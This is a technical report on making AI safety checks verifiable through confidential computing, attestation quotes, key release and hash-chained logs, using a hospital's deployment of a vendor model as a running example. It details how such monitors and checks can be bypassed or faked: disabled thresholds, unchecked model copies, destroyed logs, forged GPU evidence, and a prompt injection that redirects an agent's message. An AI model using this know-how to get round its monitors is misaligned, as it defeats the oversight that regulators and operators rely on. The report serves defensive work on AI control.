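| Policy version and settings | Use an old policy or a useless threshold | Covers the guardrail and its configuration | Covers only what is in the VM image |
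| Model | Serve weights that the probe was not fitted to | Not covered | Covers the weights and tokenizer |
| Input | Present evidence about a harmless question as evidence about another | Covered, but optional | Covered |
| Output | Change the answer after the check | Covered | Covered |
| Freshness | Reuse old evidence | No nonce in the hash of input and response | Covers a nonce |
| GPU | Compute the answer on an unprotected GPU | Not used | Includes the GPU's own attestation |

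Neither design has a separate entry for the outcome of a check. This would matter if the hospital used Zhang and colleagues' LMSM, which can release a short answer before the policy's evaluation point. The quote should therefore include the execution outcome and the evaluation schedule, so that the regulator can tell whether an answer was evaluated or ended before that point.

Hashes let the hospital prove what an answer was without sending every patient record to the regulator. The hospital could keep the text and reveal only the cases the regulator selects for inspection. However, somebody could guess a short question by hashing likely candidates and looking for a match. To prevent this, the VM should add a secret random value to each text before hashing it, and store that value with the text.

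### A proof for each answer

Proof-of-Guardrail is for developers who offer an AI agent to the public and want to prove that it uses a particular open-source guardrail. They also want to keep the agent's instructions secret, so they cannot publish the whole system.

Jin and colleagues put the guardrail and its configuration in a public wrapper program. All the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper, including any tool calls that the guardrail covers. The TEE measures the wrapper as it loads, before the developer loads the private agent into it. The measurement therefore identifies the guardrail without revealing anything about the agent.

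For each message, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and hashes the input and response together. It then has the TEE sign a document containing this hash and the wrapper's measurement. A user can compute the expected measurement from the public code and compare it with the one in the document.

The prototype ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected every change. Hashes and signatures should catch such changes, so the tests mainly show that the prototype makes the right comparisons.

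Running the guardrails and the agent in the enclave made them 25 to 38% slower. For example, the average response time for one set of prompts rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Creating the attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and a user could verify it in 5 milliseconds. Doctors would probably accept this delay.

The enclave needs its whole runtime in memory, so Jin and colleagues had to use a larger server. It cost 18.5 times as much per hour ($0.192 instead of $0.0104), but that is still only about $138 instead of $7.50 for 30 days. Neither price includes the models, which ran on outside services, so these figures are little help in estimating what the hospital would pay to protect its own GPU servers.

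Relying on an outside service also weakens the proof. The wrapper sent text to a service that ran Llama Guard 3, then acted on the reply. The attestation shows that the wrapper made this call, but not which weights the service used. Jin and colleagues say the wrapper can verify that it is connected to the genuine service, but they leave the verifier to decide whether to trust that service.

### What a valid proof leaves open

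Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a check ran as proof of safety. In their measurements on examples from ToxicChat, a collection of messages to chatbots, Llama Guard 3 found 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of what it flagged was actually unsafe. For the 46% of unsafe content that the classifier missed, the user would still receive a valid proof that it ran.

A dishonest developer can also study the wrapper's public code and write an agent whose harmful responses pass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a genuine proof with misleading advice.

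Tampering is still possible if the private agent can run commands inside the enclave. The TEE doesn't measure the agent, so the agent might then alter or bypass the guardrail without changing the wrapper's measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the developer's part to prompts that cannot execute as code. The hospital should similarly keep unreviewed application code out of the confidential VM.

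A proof for one answer also proves nothing about the others. The hospital could run a second copy of the model without the check and use the protected copy whenever the regulator asks for evidence. The doctors' application could block answers from the second copy by rejecting any answer without a valid proof, but the hospital also controls that application. The vendor might therefore withhold the key to the weights from any machine that fails attestation.

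### A signed plan for tool calls

The hospital's message monitor must check a sequence of actions as well as a final answer. KNOX, a system by Duddu and colleagues, produces evidence about such sequences. They designed it for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before releasing them. The EU's AI Act requires the authorities to give participants written proof of their activities in the sandbox.

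KNOX runs the agent in an Intel confidential VM and on an H100 GPU in confidential mode. A planning model reads the user's prompt before the agent sees any outside content, and writes an attested policy manifest. The manifest lists the expected tool calls in order, the permitted system calls, the applicable regulations and the conditions for stopping. KNOX signs it together with the prompt and the other inputs, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive version.

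An attested reference monitor then compares each proposed action with the manifest. Suppose a doctor asks the agent to read a patient's lab results and send them to the insurer. If the agent instead follows a hidden instruction in the record to send them to another address, the hash of the proposed message won't match that of the expected call, so the monitor blocks it.

KNOX uses a language model to check whether a disclosure complies with the law. The monitor describes each disclosure by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and purpose. In Duddu and colleagues' example, sending laboratory results to an insurer for payment falls under one provision of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. If the recipient is a marketing company, a different provision applies and the outcome changes.

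The attested execution graph records every proposed call, verdict and result. A regulator can recompute the hashes, compare the calls with the manifest and confirm that the expected models made the decisions. The graph also shows calls that the agent attempted and the monitor blocked, which the final answer might not reveal.

The exact comparisons with the manifest made no errors in the tests, but the legal judgements were less reliable. The monitor blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the three agent models but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it allowed 90 to 96% of lawful disclosures. The tools were simulated and returned placeholder responses, so real medical records might be harder to judge.

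Duddu and colleagues report an overhead below 1%. All the guards together added tens of milliseconds to runs that took at least several seconds, and hardware attestation accounted for about 4 milliseconds of this. However, the figure excludes the overhead of running the agent in a TEE, for which they cite earlier benchmarks of less than 7%. It also excludes model computation, including the time the legal judge takes to reach a decision. A hospital adding KNOX to an unprotected service would be slowed by all of these.

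The threat model assumes that an attacker can change only the outside content the agent reads. It excludes attacks that need physical access to the server, and side channels could still leak confidential data. It also assumes that the user's prompt can be trusted. If a malicious doctor asked for an improper transfer, the planner might write it into the manifest, and then only the legal judge could stop it.

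Exact plans are also restrictive. After reading one record, an agent may reasonably need another that the planner did not expect, and KNOX would block that call. Duddu and colleagues consider this acceptable in a sandbox, where the share of blocked actions helps a regulator decide whether to approve the system. In daily use at the hospital, these blocks could quickly become a reason to switch the monitor off.

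### Properties of the model

PAL\*M can also prove facts about the model itself. Chantasantitam and colleagues treat fine-tuning, evaluation and answering a question as operations with inputs and outputs. A confidential VM carries out each operation, hashes its inputs and outputs, and signs the result. For an evaluation, the evidence covers the model, its tokenizer, the test data and the score.

The hospital could use this when the vendor supplies new weights. The vendor might prove that it tested those exact weights on an agreed test, without showing them to the hospital or the regulator. Evidence from the live service would contain the same hash of the weights, linking the tested model to the one that answered a doctor.

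The standard evaluation covers the model but not an activation probe. The hospital would have to define a new operation that also hashes the probe's weights and threshold and measures how many dangerous prompts the probe catches. PAL\*M's design allows this. The resulting proof would show that the probe and the new weights had worked together on the test set, which separate hashes of the files could not show.

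Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, to verify that, under their assumptions, a dishonest service cannot forge this evidence. The analysis covers a formal model of the protocol, so a programming error in the actual system could still break this guarantee. They report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations.

### What changes after launch

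A launch measurement records the VM's state at startup. Suppose the hospital starts the engine at 8 a.m. with a probe threshold of 0.7. At 10 a.m., an administrator uses a settings page to raise the threshold to 1.1, which no score can reach. If the regulator asks for a quote at 11 a.m., the quote will still contain the 8 a.m. measurement and match the reference value. Camargo makes the same point about audits, noting that one model can behave differently on two dates because the policy around it has changed.

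The simplest solution is to make the settings impossible to change while the VM runs. The hospital would then restart the VM with a new image for each policy update, which would change the measurement. This suits policies that rarely change, but an urgent update would interrupt the doctors' work unless the hospital had a second VM ready.

Alternatively, the VM can put a hash of the current policy in every quote. The measured code has to compute this hash from the settings it applies to the request. If it hashes a file on disk instead, an administrator could change the settings in memory without changing the hash. The regulator can trust the hash only after reviewing the code that computes it, but the launch measurement shows that this code was in the image.

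PAL\*M has a similar problem with training data that is too large to keep in protected memory. The host could alter a record on the disk after the VM had hashed it, so PAL\*M hashes each record when it is used. Training usually reads records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. PAL\*M turns each record and its position into a number and multiplies the numbers in a finite field, so the order of reading doesn't affect the product.

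This can be slow for large datasets. Computing a statistic over BookCorpus, a large collection of novels, took 577 minutes with this method and 332 minutes without any hashing. A policy module's settings might fill a few kilobytes, so the engine could hash them for every request with almost no delay.

Intel's hardware also has run-time registers for recording later changes. Software can add a new hash to a register but cannot restore an earlier value while the VM is running. If the engine added the digest of each new policy before applying it, the quote would reflect the whole sequence of updates.

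KNOX does not yet use these registers for its system-call filters. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the quote covers the list of permitted calls, but that a verifier cannot use it to confirm that KNOX installed the filters enforcing that list. Elsewhere they say that a verifier can confirm that the kernel enforces the policy, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The filters matter because the reference monitor alone stopped 74 of 100 forbidden system calls in a test, while the monitor and filters together stopped all 100. They plan to add the installed filters to a register.

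Camargo also proposes a signed log of policy changes. Hashes in a quote show the regulator which policies the hospital has used, and the log could record who approved each one and why. The regulator would still have to decide whether the policies were acceptable, because the hardware can attest to a policy even if its threshold is useless.

### What the GPU's attestation covers

The probe's arithmetic runs on the GPU, which has its own attestation report. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) examined GPU attestation on an H100. NVIDIA publishes few details, so they combined its patents and open-source code with observations of a running system.

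NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs reports. A verifier program in the confidential VM checks a chain of five certificates leading up to NVIDIA's root certificate and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether any has been revoked.

The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that initialises the card. The verifier gets NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the hashes in the report. If everything matches, the comparison confirms that the VM is connected to a genuine GPU in an expected state.

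Gu and colleagues do not list GPU kernels among the measured components. Kernels reach the GPU later, while the application is running. The confidential VM encrypts each kernel before it crosses the untrusted connection, and the GPU decrypts it into protected memory and checks that nobody altered it on the way. This protects whatever kernel the VM sends, but the GPU does not compare it with a list of approved kernels.

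The regulator can therefore learn about the probe's kernel only through evidence about the VM. If the VM image contains the compiled GPU code, the launch measurement covers it. If the engine compiles the code at startup, the measurement covers the source and compiler in the image, and the regulator has to trust that they produce the expected result. If the engine downloads a kernel after launch, the measurement doesn't cover it unless the measured code checks the kernel's digest before loading it.

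For the hospital, this means putting the policy author's object, the linker and the recorded digests in the image, and blocking other sources of GPU code. The GPU's report is still needed because without it the VM might send the probe and the patient data to a GPU without confidential mode. But that report would look the same whether or not the engine used the probe.

The quote the regulator receives should also include the GPU's report or a hash of it. Otherwise the regulator must rely on the VM's statement that it checked the GPU. PAL\*M and KNOX both include the GPU's evidence.

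### Recording what the GPU executed

A correct kernel can still do the wrong thing after it has loaded. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, July 2026) reports that NVIDIA's GPUs do not separate memory for data from memory for code, so a memory bug can let an attacker redirect a kernel or add instructions. The system it describes records the path a program took and sends the record to a verifier, a technique known as control-flow attestation. Santos-Grueiro's system, also called WarpGuard, instead stops a kernel before a forbidden jump.

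The verifier has a map of the permitted paths through the processor's code and each GPU kernel. A policy lists which kernels each launch instruction may start, and with how many threads. The verifier could use this policy to detect that the engine had launched a genuine kernel in the wrong place, such as one without the probe where the version with the probe should run. Separate records of the processor and the GPU might each look normal in that case.

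WarpGuard keeps its records small by making one entry for each warp instead of one for each thread. If the threads in a warp take different branches, it makes a separate entry for each group. Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced a published attack that overwrites a return address on the GPU, and the verifier detected the forbidden jump.

The WarpGuard paper tests only this attack. It argues from the design that WarpGuard would also detect altered or substituted kernels and changed launch settings, but in the prototype a person has to compare the launches with the policy by hand. The prototype also collects the processor's path without verifying it.

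Its method of identifying kernels seems too weak to stop a hostile operator. The implementation hashes only the position and operation code of each instruction, although according to the security analysis the hash covers all of the instruction's bytes. If the implementation works as described, somebody could change a constant such as the probe's threshold without changing the hash. The hash function, FNV-1a, also isn't designed to resist deliberate collisions. The hospital would need a cryptographic hash of the complete machine code and its data.

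The largest drawback is slower inference. On eight image-processing models, recording every basic block (a stretch of code without branches) made it 15.5 to 120 times slower. Recording only function entries reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times. Most of the overhead came from the tools that insert the recording code, and Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest that future GPUs could record paths in hardware.

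WarpGuard also depends on the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's runtime software being trustworthy, and the hospital administers all three. It doesn't cover kernels compiled while the application runs, which some serving engines need. If the engine has an ordinary setting for skipping the probe, the map of permitted paths includes the branch that skips it, and WarpGuard does not claim to detect an attacker who changes the setting. Removing that branch from the engine would take less work than recording every time the engine takes it.

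### Logs that reveal alterations

A regulator usually investigates after the event, so it needs a log that the hospital cannot rewrite unnoticed. KNOX links its log entries in a hash chain. For entry *i*, it computes

*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *seq*ᵢ ‖ *m*ᵢ),

where H is a hash function, *c*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous link, *seq*ᵢ is the entry's number, *m*ᵢ is a hash of its contents and ‖ joins the pieces together. The last link is called the head. Changing, removing or reordering an entry changes every later link, so anyone who already has the correct head can detect the alteration.

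Checking the links of an unsigned hash chain catches an edit only if the editor did not recompute them. Suppose entry 3 of a five-entry log shows that the monitor was off. An administrator could rewrite entry 3 and recalculate the links for entries 3, 4 and 5. The new log would be consistent, and a regulator with no earlier copy of the head would have nothing to compare it with. The administrator could also delete entries 4 and 5, and the check would not detect it because the first three entries form a valid chain on their own.

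KNOX closes this gap by putting the log's head in a hardware-signed quote. The quote also covers a hash of the graph's structure, which shows how the work of several agents fits together. If the administrator rewrites or shortens the log, its head no longer matches the quote, and the administrator cannot obtain a quote for the new head without running the genuine software.

KNOX needs only one hardware quote for the whole graph. It creates a signing key inside the VM at startup, includes the public half in the quote, and signs individual entries with the private half. Each signature takes about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 4 milliseconds for a hardware quote.

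The signed head protects the entries that reached the log, but the hospital could still withhold a complete log, and an administrator could destroy a log before KNOX signs it. Duddu and colleagues say that if the host stops the process, the whole run is lost from memory, including any attestations in progress. An administrator who saw an embarrassing entry could therefore shut down the VM and claim that it crashed.

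The hospital could reduce this risk by sending the regulator a numbered notice before each run. It would then have to explain any notice without a finished log. For a continuous service, the VM could send a signed head every few minutes, so a sudden shutdown would destroy only the most recent entries. The regulator or another independent body should store these heads, because copies kept only by the hospital could disappear with the log.

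### Buying attested inference

Chantasantitam and colleagues name Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as providers of GPUs with confidential computing. A company that rents one of these GPUs can build an attested service around a model whose weights it has. If the model's developer offers the attested service instead, the developer has to give customers evidence about each answer or session.

Some developers have studied the idea. Jin and colleagues cite a June 2025 Anthropic technical report on running models inside trusted virtual machines. Neither a research report nor a provider's statement that it uses confidential computing gives customers anything to verify.

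A hospital considering a hosted service should ask for a sample attestation quote, the reference values, the source code or an independent review of the measured image, and a tool for checking them. It should also ask whether the evidence covers the safety checks, because an image can keep data private without containing any safety checks.

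## Make the model unusable without the check

Protecting the policy module achieves little if the hospital has a readable copy of the vendor's weights. Its administrators could run the weights on another server without the module, while the original installation continued to produce valid attestation evidence.

The check binds the hospital only if the hospital needs something it cannot get without the module. For model weights, this can be a decryption key. The vendor delivers the weights encrypted, and a key service provides the key only after attestation evidence shows that the approved software is running, a process known as key release. The hospital can still copy the encrypted files but cannot use them without the key.

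Credentials can serve the same purpose for tools. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends a mediator outside the model that applies fixed rules to each proposed action and releases credentials only for actions it approves. If only the hospital's message monitor had credentials for the messaging system, the model and the application's developers couldn't bypass the monitor. But the hospital's administrators run the messaging system and could issue new credentials. They couldn't do the same with the weights, which come from outside the hospital.

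### Open-weight and hosted models

Key release fails for open-weight models, because the hospital can download a readable copy. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes that companies that must run AI on their own premises are often limited to open models or models they build themselves. In both cases the operator already has the weights.

If a vendor fine-tunes an open model and withholds its version, the hospital would lose the vendor's improvements by removing the check, but it could still use the original model. Withholding the version might be enough to protect a check on medical letters if the original model writes them badly, but it would not protect the biological-weapons probe if the original model already has the dangerous knowledge.

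An outside organisation could also make its cooperation depend on the check. For example, an insurer could accept electronic messages only from an attested installation. But this would protect only the messages sent to that insurer.

A developer that hosts its own model would be withholding the key from itself. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. Key release can protect a model owner from a separate service provider, such as a cloud company. It can also stop an employee from running the weights elsewhere, if no employee can approve a release alone. It cannot stop a developer that decides as an organisation to run its model without the checks, as Anthropic does with some of the safeguards for Mythos 5.1.

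The customer of a hosted model can withhold only its own data. It could encrypt each prompt so that only an attested image containing the check could decrypt it. The developer then couldn't process that customer's prompts without the check, but could still run an unchecked copy for everyone else. This would suit a hospital that wants to protect patient details, but would do little for a regulator worried about biological weapons.

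### NVIDIA's reference architecture

The hospital's arrangement, with a proprietary model on the customer's own servers, is the one where key release works best. NVIDIA has a reference architecture for it, last updated on June 1, 2026. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the process, which in the hospital would go as follows:

1. The vendor builds and signs an image for a confidential VM, encrypts the weights and writes the key-release policy. It loads the keys and the policy into a key management system on the hospital's premises.
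2. The hospital configures its servers, puts the GPUs into confidential mode and launches the vendor's image.
3. The VM sends fresh evidence about the processor, the GPU and the image to a verifier, which compares it with the reference values and the policy.
4. A key broker, part of the key management system, confirms who is asking for the key and what the verifier concluded.
5. The broker sends the key into the VM over a secure channel.
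6. The software in the VM reads the weights inside protected memory, and the engine starts accepting requests.

The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, an unexpected image, disabled security features, revoked supporting certificates and a GPU in an unapproved state. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* says the system must fail closed on any mismatch. The system must also log attestations and key releases without recording prompts, responses, keys or weights.

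Evidence about the GPU alone would be weaker because, according to Intel, the GPU's protection relies on the processor's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and manage the channel between them.

If the hospital's administrators moved the encrypted weights to an ordinary server, that server could not produce the required evidence. If they launched their own image on the approved hardware, the image's measurement would not match. In either case, the broker would not release the key.

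However, the key is tied to the contents of the approved image, which doesn't normally include a safety check. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* lists the serving engine, an attestation client, startup code, GPU libraries, certificate setup and health endpoints, and "nothing else". The vendor would have to add the policy module. It would also have to make sure the engine calls the module on every request, because the broker makes its decision before the first request arrives.

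NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a working version that uses software from Fortanix, a confidential-computing company. One Fortanix product verifies the VM, and another stores and releases the keys. NVIDIA validated this version on Dell servers, each with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs.

### Who controls the key

The architecture separates seven roles. The table applies NVIDIA's division to the hospital.

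| NVIDIA's role | In the hospital example | Controls | Should not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The vendor | Weights, image contents, key-release policy | Access to the hospital's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Enterprise data owner | The hospital's management | Permitted users, data handling and retention | Readable weights, model keys or model internals |
| Platform operator | The hospital's IT staff | Servers, firmware, networks, launching the VM | Readable weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
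| Confidential-computing software provider | A supplier such as Fortanix | Attestation and measurement software | Production keys, unless it runs the key-release service |
| Application developer | The hospital's developers | The application, its prompts and its logging | Readable weights or model keys |
| Key-release authority | Undecided | Reference values, verifier policy, key management | Control of the host or VM by default |
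| End user | Doctors | Prompts and files | Model internals or administrative control |

The architecture aims to protect the vendor's model and the hospital's data, so it has no separate role for the policy author or the regulator. For the runtime check, the most important choice is who acts as the key-release authority, because whoever sets the reference values can approve an image that lacks the policy module.

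NVIDIA's documents divide this work differently. For a variant of the architecture that uses Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, *Primary Roles* assigns the verifier, the reference-value service and the key-release service to the model provider, which can delegate them. But in the Kubernetes edition of *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the software provider and the platform operator register the reference values. In this example the platform operator is the hospital, which the check is supposed to constrain. If hospital staff could register any image, they could register one without the probe and receive the key.

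The vendor should therefore approve each reference value itself, or appoint an independent authority to do so. The key management system can be located at the hospital, but hospital staff should not be able to change its policy.

The vendor is the natural party to sign the image, because the image contains the vendor's engine and receives the vendor's key. Before signing, the vendor would verify the policy author's signature on the module. The regulator's testing laboratory could then review the source, rebuild the image and confirm that the measurement matches. The key-release policy could require both the vendor and the laboratory to approve any change.

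This would still not bind the vendor, which has the original weights and can encrypt another copy under a different policy. The vendor has its own reasons to keep the biological-weapons probe, but it might agree to drop the text filter if the hospital complained about it. The regulator would need legal powers over both companies to prevent that.

### What NVIDIA says is not protected

NVIDIA says the architecture does not cover risks from a malicious image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs what users send, a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, side channels, or physical attacks.

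A malicious image is mainly a risk to the hospital. The vendor's image processes patient records, and it has no interactive login that the hospital could use to inspect it. The vendor could leave out the text filter or send records to itself. For sensitive deployments, NVIDIA suggests source review, outside audits, an inventory of the software's components or evidence that others can reproduce the build. The hospital can also limit the VM to the few network connections it needs.

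Vulnerable inference code threatens the vendor and the regulator as well. Once the key is released, the weights are readable inside the VM. If the serving engine has a serious flaw, a crafted request might let an attacker run code there, disable the probe and copy the weights out, all without changing the launch measurement. The vendor could not disable that readable copy by refusing future keys.

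The hospital's network rules give the vendor little protection against theft of the weights, since the hospital may be the one trying to take them. The image should therefore limit its own outgoing connections and contain as little code as possible. A compromised key-release administrator could approve an image with no policy module, without needing a flaw in the engine.

### Updating a policy and blocking the old one

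Changing the threshold in the image changes the measurement, so the VM no longer gets the key. This stops an administrator from quietly raising the threshold before a restart. It also blocks legitimate updates until the key-release authority approves the new measurement.

Suppose version 4 of the image contains a probe with a known weakness, and version 5 fixes it. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for new measurements, approval of the change and preserved rollback values, which presumably let staff return to the old image if the new one fails. But as long as the verifier still accepts version 4, the hospital can reinstall it with the weak probe and still get the key.

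The reference values should therefore change in stages:

| Stage | Accepted versions | If the hospital starts version 4 | If the hospital starts version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 4 | It gets the key | The broker refuses |
| During a short trial | 4 and 5 | It gets the key | It gets the key |
| After the trial | 5 | The broker refuses | It gets the key |
| After a serious fault in version 5 | 4, until a fixed date | It gets the key until that date | The broker refuses |

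In the last stage, the authority accepts a known weakness for a limited time to keep the service running. If the weakness in version 4 is too serious, the authority should accept neither version. NVIDIA's interface requirements support this scheme because they cover the expiry and revocation of reference values and require logs to include the policy version. A regulator could use those logs to see when the hospital went back to an old version.

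A copy of version 4 that is already running can continue after version 4 is removed from the list, because the copy has the key in memory. Microsoft proposes treating key release as a renewable lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. With a 24-hour lease, that copy would have to stop within a day of the removal. The code in the image would have to erase the key and the readable weights when the lease ran out, and it would need a clock that the host could not set back.

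Replacing the encryption key is no substitute for this, because someone at the hospital who had obtained the old key and kept the old encrypted files could still read those weights.

Leases are harder to manage at sites without a reliable connection. Microsoft says that disconnected sites cannot depend on live revocation or policy updates, and have to verify and enforce locally. A key broker inside the hospital would keep working during an internet outage, but it would not be notified that the vendor had withdrawn version 4. The vendor could make the broker stop renewing leases after a few days without contact, but the hospital would then need another way to do the work when the model became unavailable.

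If rebuilding the image for every small change is too slow, the vendor could let the image load a signed policy file after launch. In its post, Microsoft explains that attestation alone would then be insufficient because an approved runtime can still load a poisoned file. The verifier also needs evidence of where the file came from and how it was built.

A signed policy file brings back the problem of old versions. The image could record the latest version it had used and reject anything older, but an administrator could restore the VM's disk, including that record, from an older backup. The key broker could instead send the minimum acceptable policy version with the key, and the measured code would then refuse to serve requests under an older policy.

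### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing decryption keys. It lets a model's developer set the conditions under which someone else's machine may decrypt the weights, and withdraw access later if those conditions change. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the release includes only a preview specification, a Python toolkit and a public suite of 91 tests.

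The exchange follows the same pattern as NVIDIA's. The workload's attestation evidence includes a transport key for that launch. If the evidence passes, the broker encrypts the weights' key for that workload. Without the transport key in the evidence, an administrator might present evidence from a genuine VM and collect the weights' key on another machine.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests also use synthetic root certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU.

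A successful run therefore shows only that the reference code makes the right decisions on invented evidence. The code might still mishandle evidence from real chips, and a hospital administrator might still be able to get the key. The vendor would have to repeat the tests on the hospital's servers. As with NVIDIA's architecture, it would also have to include the policy module in the measured workload, or the standard would protect the weights without enforcing any check.

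### The cost of confidential mode

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises performance comparable to that of unencrypted models. Measurements support this for some workloads, but other workloads lose more than a third of their throughput.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that confidential mode reduced throughput by 4.4 to 7.5% when running Llama 2 7B with vLLM on one H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. The loss shrank as batches and prompts grew. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger loss on one H100, because the tests repeatedly swapped three models in and out of the GPU's memory and confidential mode has to encrypt the weights on their way to the GPU each time. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, which is equivalent to a loss of about 31 to 41%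 with it.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the two modes on a server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, which belong to the newer Blackwell generation. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in low figures, but they report the configurations that performed badly.

| Workload | Source | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
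|---|---|---|
| One H100, Llama 2 7B on vLLM | Chrapek and colleagues | 4.4–7.5% |
| One H100, swapping three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | About 31–41% |
| One B200, Qwen3-8B on the standard version of SGLang, another serving engine | Asad and Grunseid | 34–39% |
| One B200, Qwen2.5-72B on a patched version of SGLang | Asad and Grunseid | Usually around 1%, at most 6.5% |
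| Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 2,048-token answers | Asad and Grunseid | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, the same model and answer length | Asad and Grunseid | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, the same model, 256-token answers | Asad and Grunseid | About 14% |

Training on eight B200s, which would matter if the hospital fine-tuned the model, took about 10 to 13% longer in the better configurations.

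The GPU's arithmetic is almost unaffected. The delays come from encrypted communication between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs. On a single B200, each GPU kernel launch took about 12 microseconds longer. Even with CUDA graphs, vLLM needed about 185 launches per generation step, so each step took about 2.2 milliseconds longer. With a 9-billion-parameter model and a batch of eight, throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

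Without CUDA graphs, the same setup produced only 127 tokens per second in confidential mode. A probe that relied on a Python hook would need the graphs off, so it would make generation much slower inside a confidential VM.

Standard SGLang slows down so much for a different reason. It normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next step, but confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy to finish. The patched version moves the copying to a separate thread, which removes most of the delay. The hospital should ask which version of SGLang a vendor used before accepting the vendor's overhead figure.

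When a model runs on several GPUs, the largest delay comes from encrypted traffic while the model reads the prompt. A long answer spreads this delay over more tokens, so a hospital where most answers are short should expect a performance loss closer to 14% than to 3%.

A policy update that uses a new image also requires reloading the weights. On the B200, data reached the GPU at between 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 without it. At those speeds, a 70-gigabyte model would take 7 to 20 seconds to copy instead of about 1.4. These times exclude attestation and VM startup, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure, so a complete restart would take longer.

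The hospital could not recover the lost speed by switching off confidential mode, because the verifier would then not release the key. The hospital would have to buy more GPUs or ask the vendor to relax the key-release policy.

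## Find out what the hardware cannot guarantee

Key release protects the check only if the evidence it relies on is true. If the hospital could forge that evidence, the broker would send the key to a machine where nothing protects the policy module. If the hospital's GPUs have no confidential mode, they cannot produce the evidence.

### GPUs without confidential mode

On an ordinary GPU server, the probe depends on the operating-system kernel, the GPU driver, the CUDA runtime, the serving engine and the launcher, plus a hypervisor if the engine runs in a virtual machine. A change to any of them can affect the probe or the data it receives. For example, the driver loads code onto the GPU and manages its memory, so whoever controls the driver also controls the probe's GPU kernel and scores.

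The GPU's firmware belongs on the list too. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that the vendor signs this firmware but keeps its source closed, so neither the hospital nor the regulator can examine it.

A host administrator can replace nearly everything on this list. Signed modules, pinned digests and execution records protect the check from doctors, the application's developers and a model acting through its tools, but they give no assurance against the administrator, who can rewrite the software that produces all the evidence that the check ran. Signing an execution record doesn't help if the administrator can read the signing key in memory. The GPU also has no independent record to compare with the execution record. According to Monfared and colleagues, a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's usage counters,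 and even the H100 has no sealed log.

The hospital could run the engine's host process in a confidential VM and keep its ordinary GPUs. This would protect the memory of the text filter and message monitor, which can run on CPUs. But the probe's GPU kernel, weights and scores would still be on a device that the host machine can access, and the VM could not verify that the GPU had done the work it was sent.

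A small model could run without the GPU, which would put the probe in the same TEE as the model. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models on Intel processors inside TEEs, which reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20% compared with running on the same processors without a TEE. However, the 70-billion-parameter version needed two processors and exceeded their limit for acceptable service of 200 milliseconds per token.

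Sharing a GPU with other customers adds a separate risk, because one customer can learn something about another's work from timing and contention for the hardware, possibly including which safety policy is active.

### Evidence from timing and memory

Software-based attestation is meant to detect altered code without relying on a secret key inside the GPU. A verifier sends a random challenge, and the device computes a checksum of its own code as fast as the hardware allows. Altered code would have to do extra work to give the right answer, so its answer should arrive late. SAGE, a research system for NVIDIA's A100, applies this method to GPUs and runs the verifier in an Intel enclave on the same server.

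The method works only if the verifier knows which GPU is responding and that GPU's maximum speed, because a faster GPU could hide the extra work. SAGE also relies on Intel's enclaves, so a break of those would undermine it.

Monfared and colleagues try to measure something simpler, which is how busy a GPU is. A challenger sends it one of four kinds of task and times the response:

- A search for an input whose hash falls below a target. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the GPU needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the challenger can set the amount of parallel work.
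- A chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra cores cannot shorten the chain.
- Large matrix multiplications, which use the same specialised units as language models.
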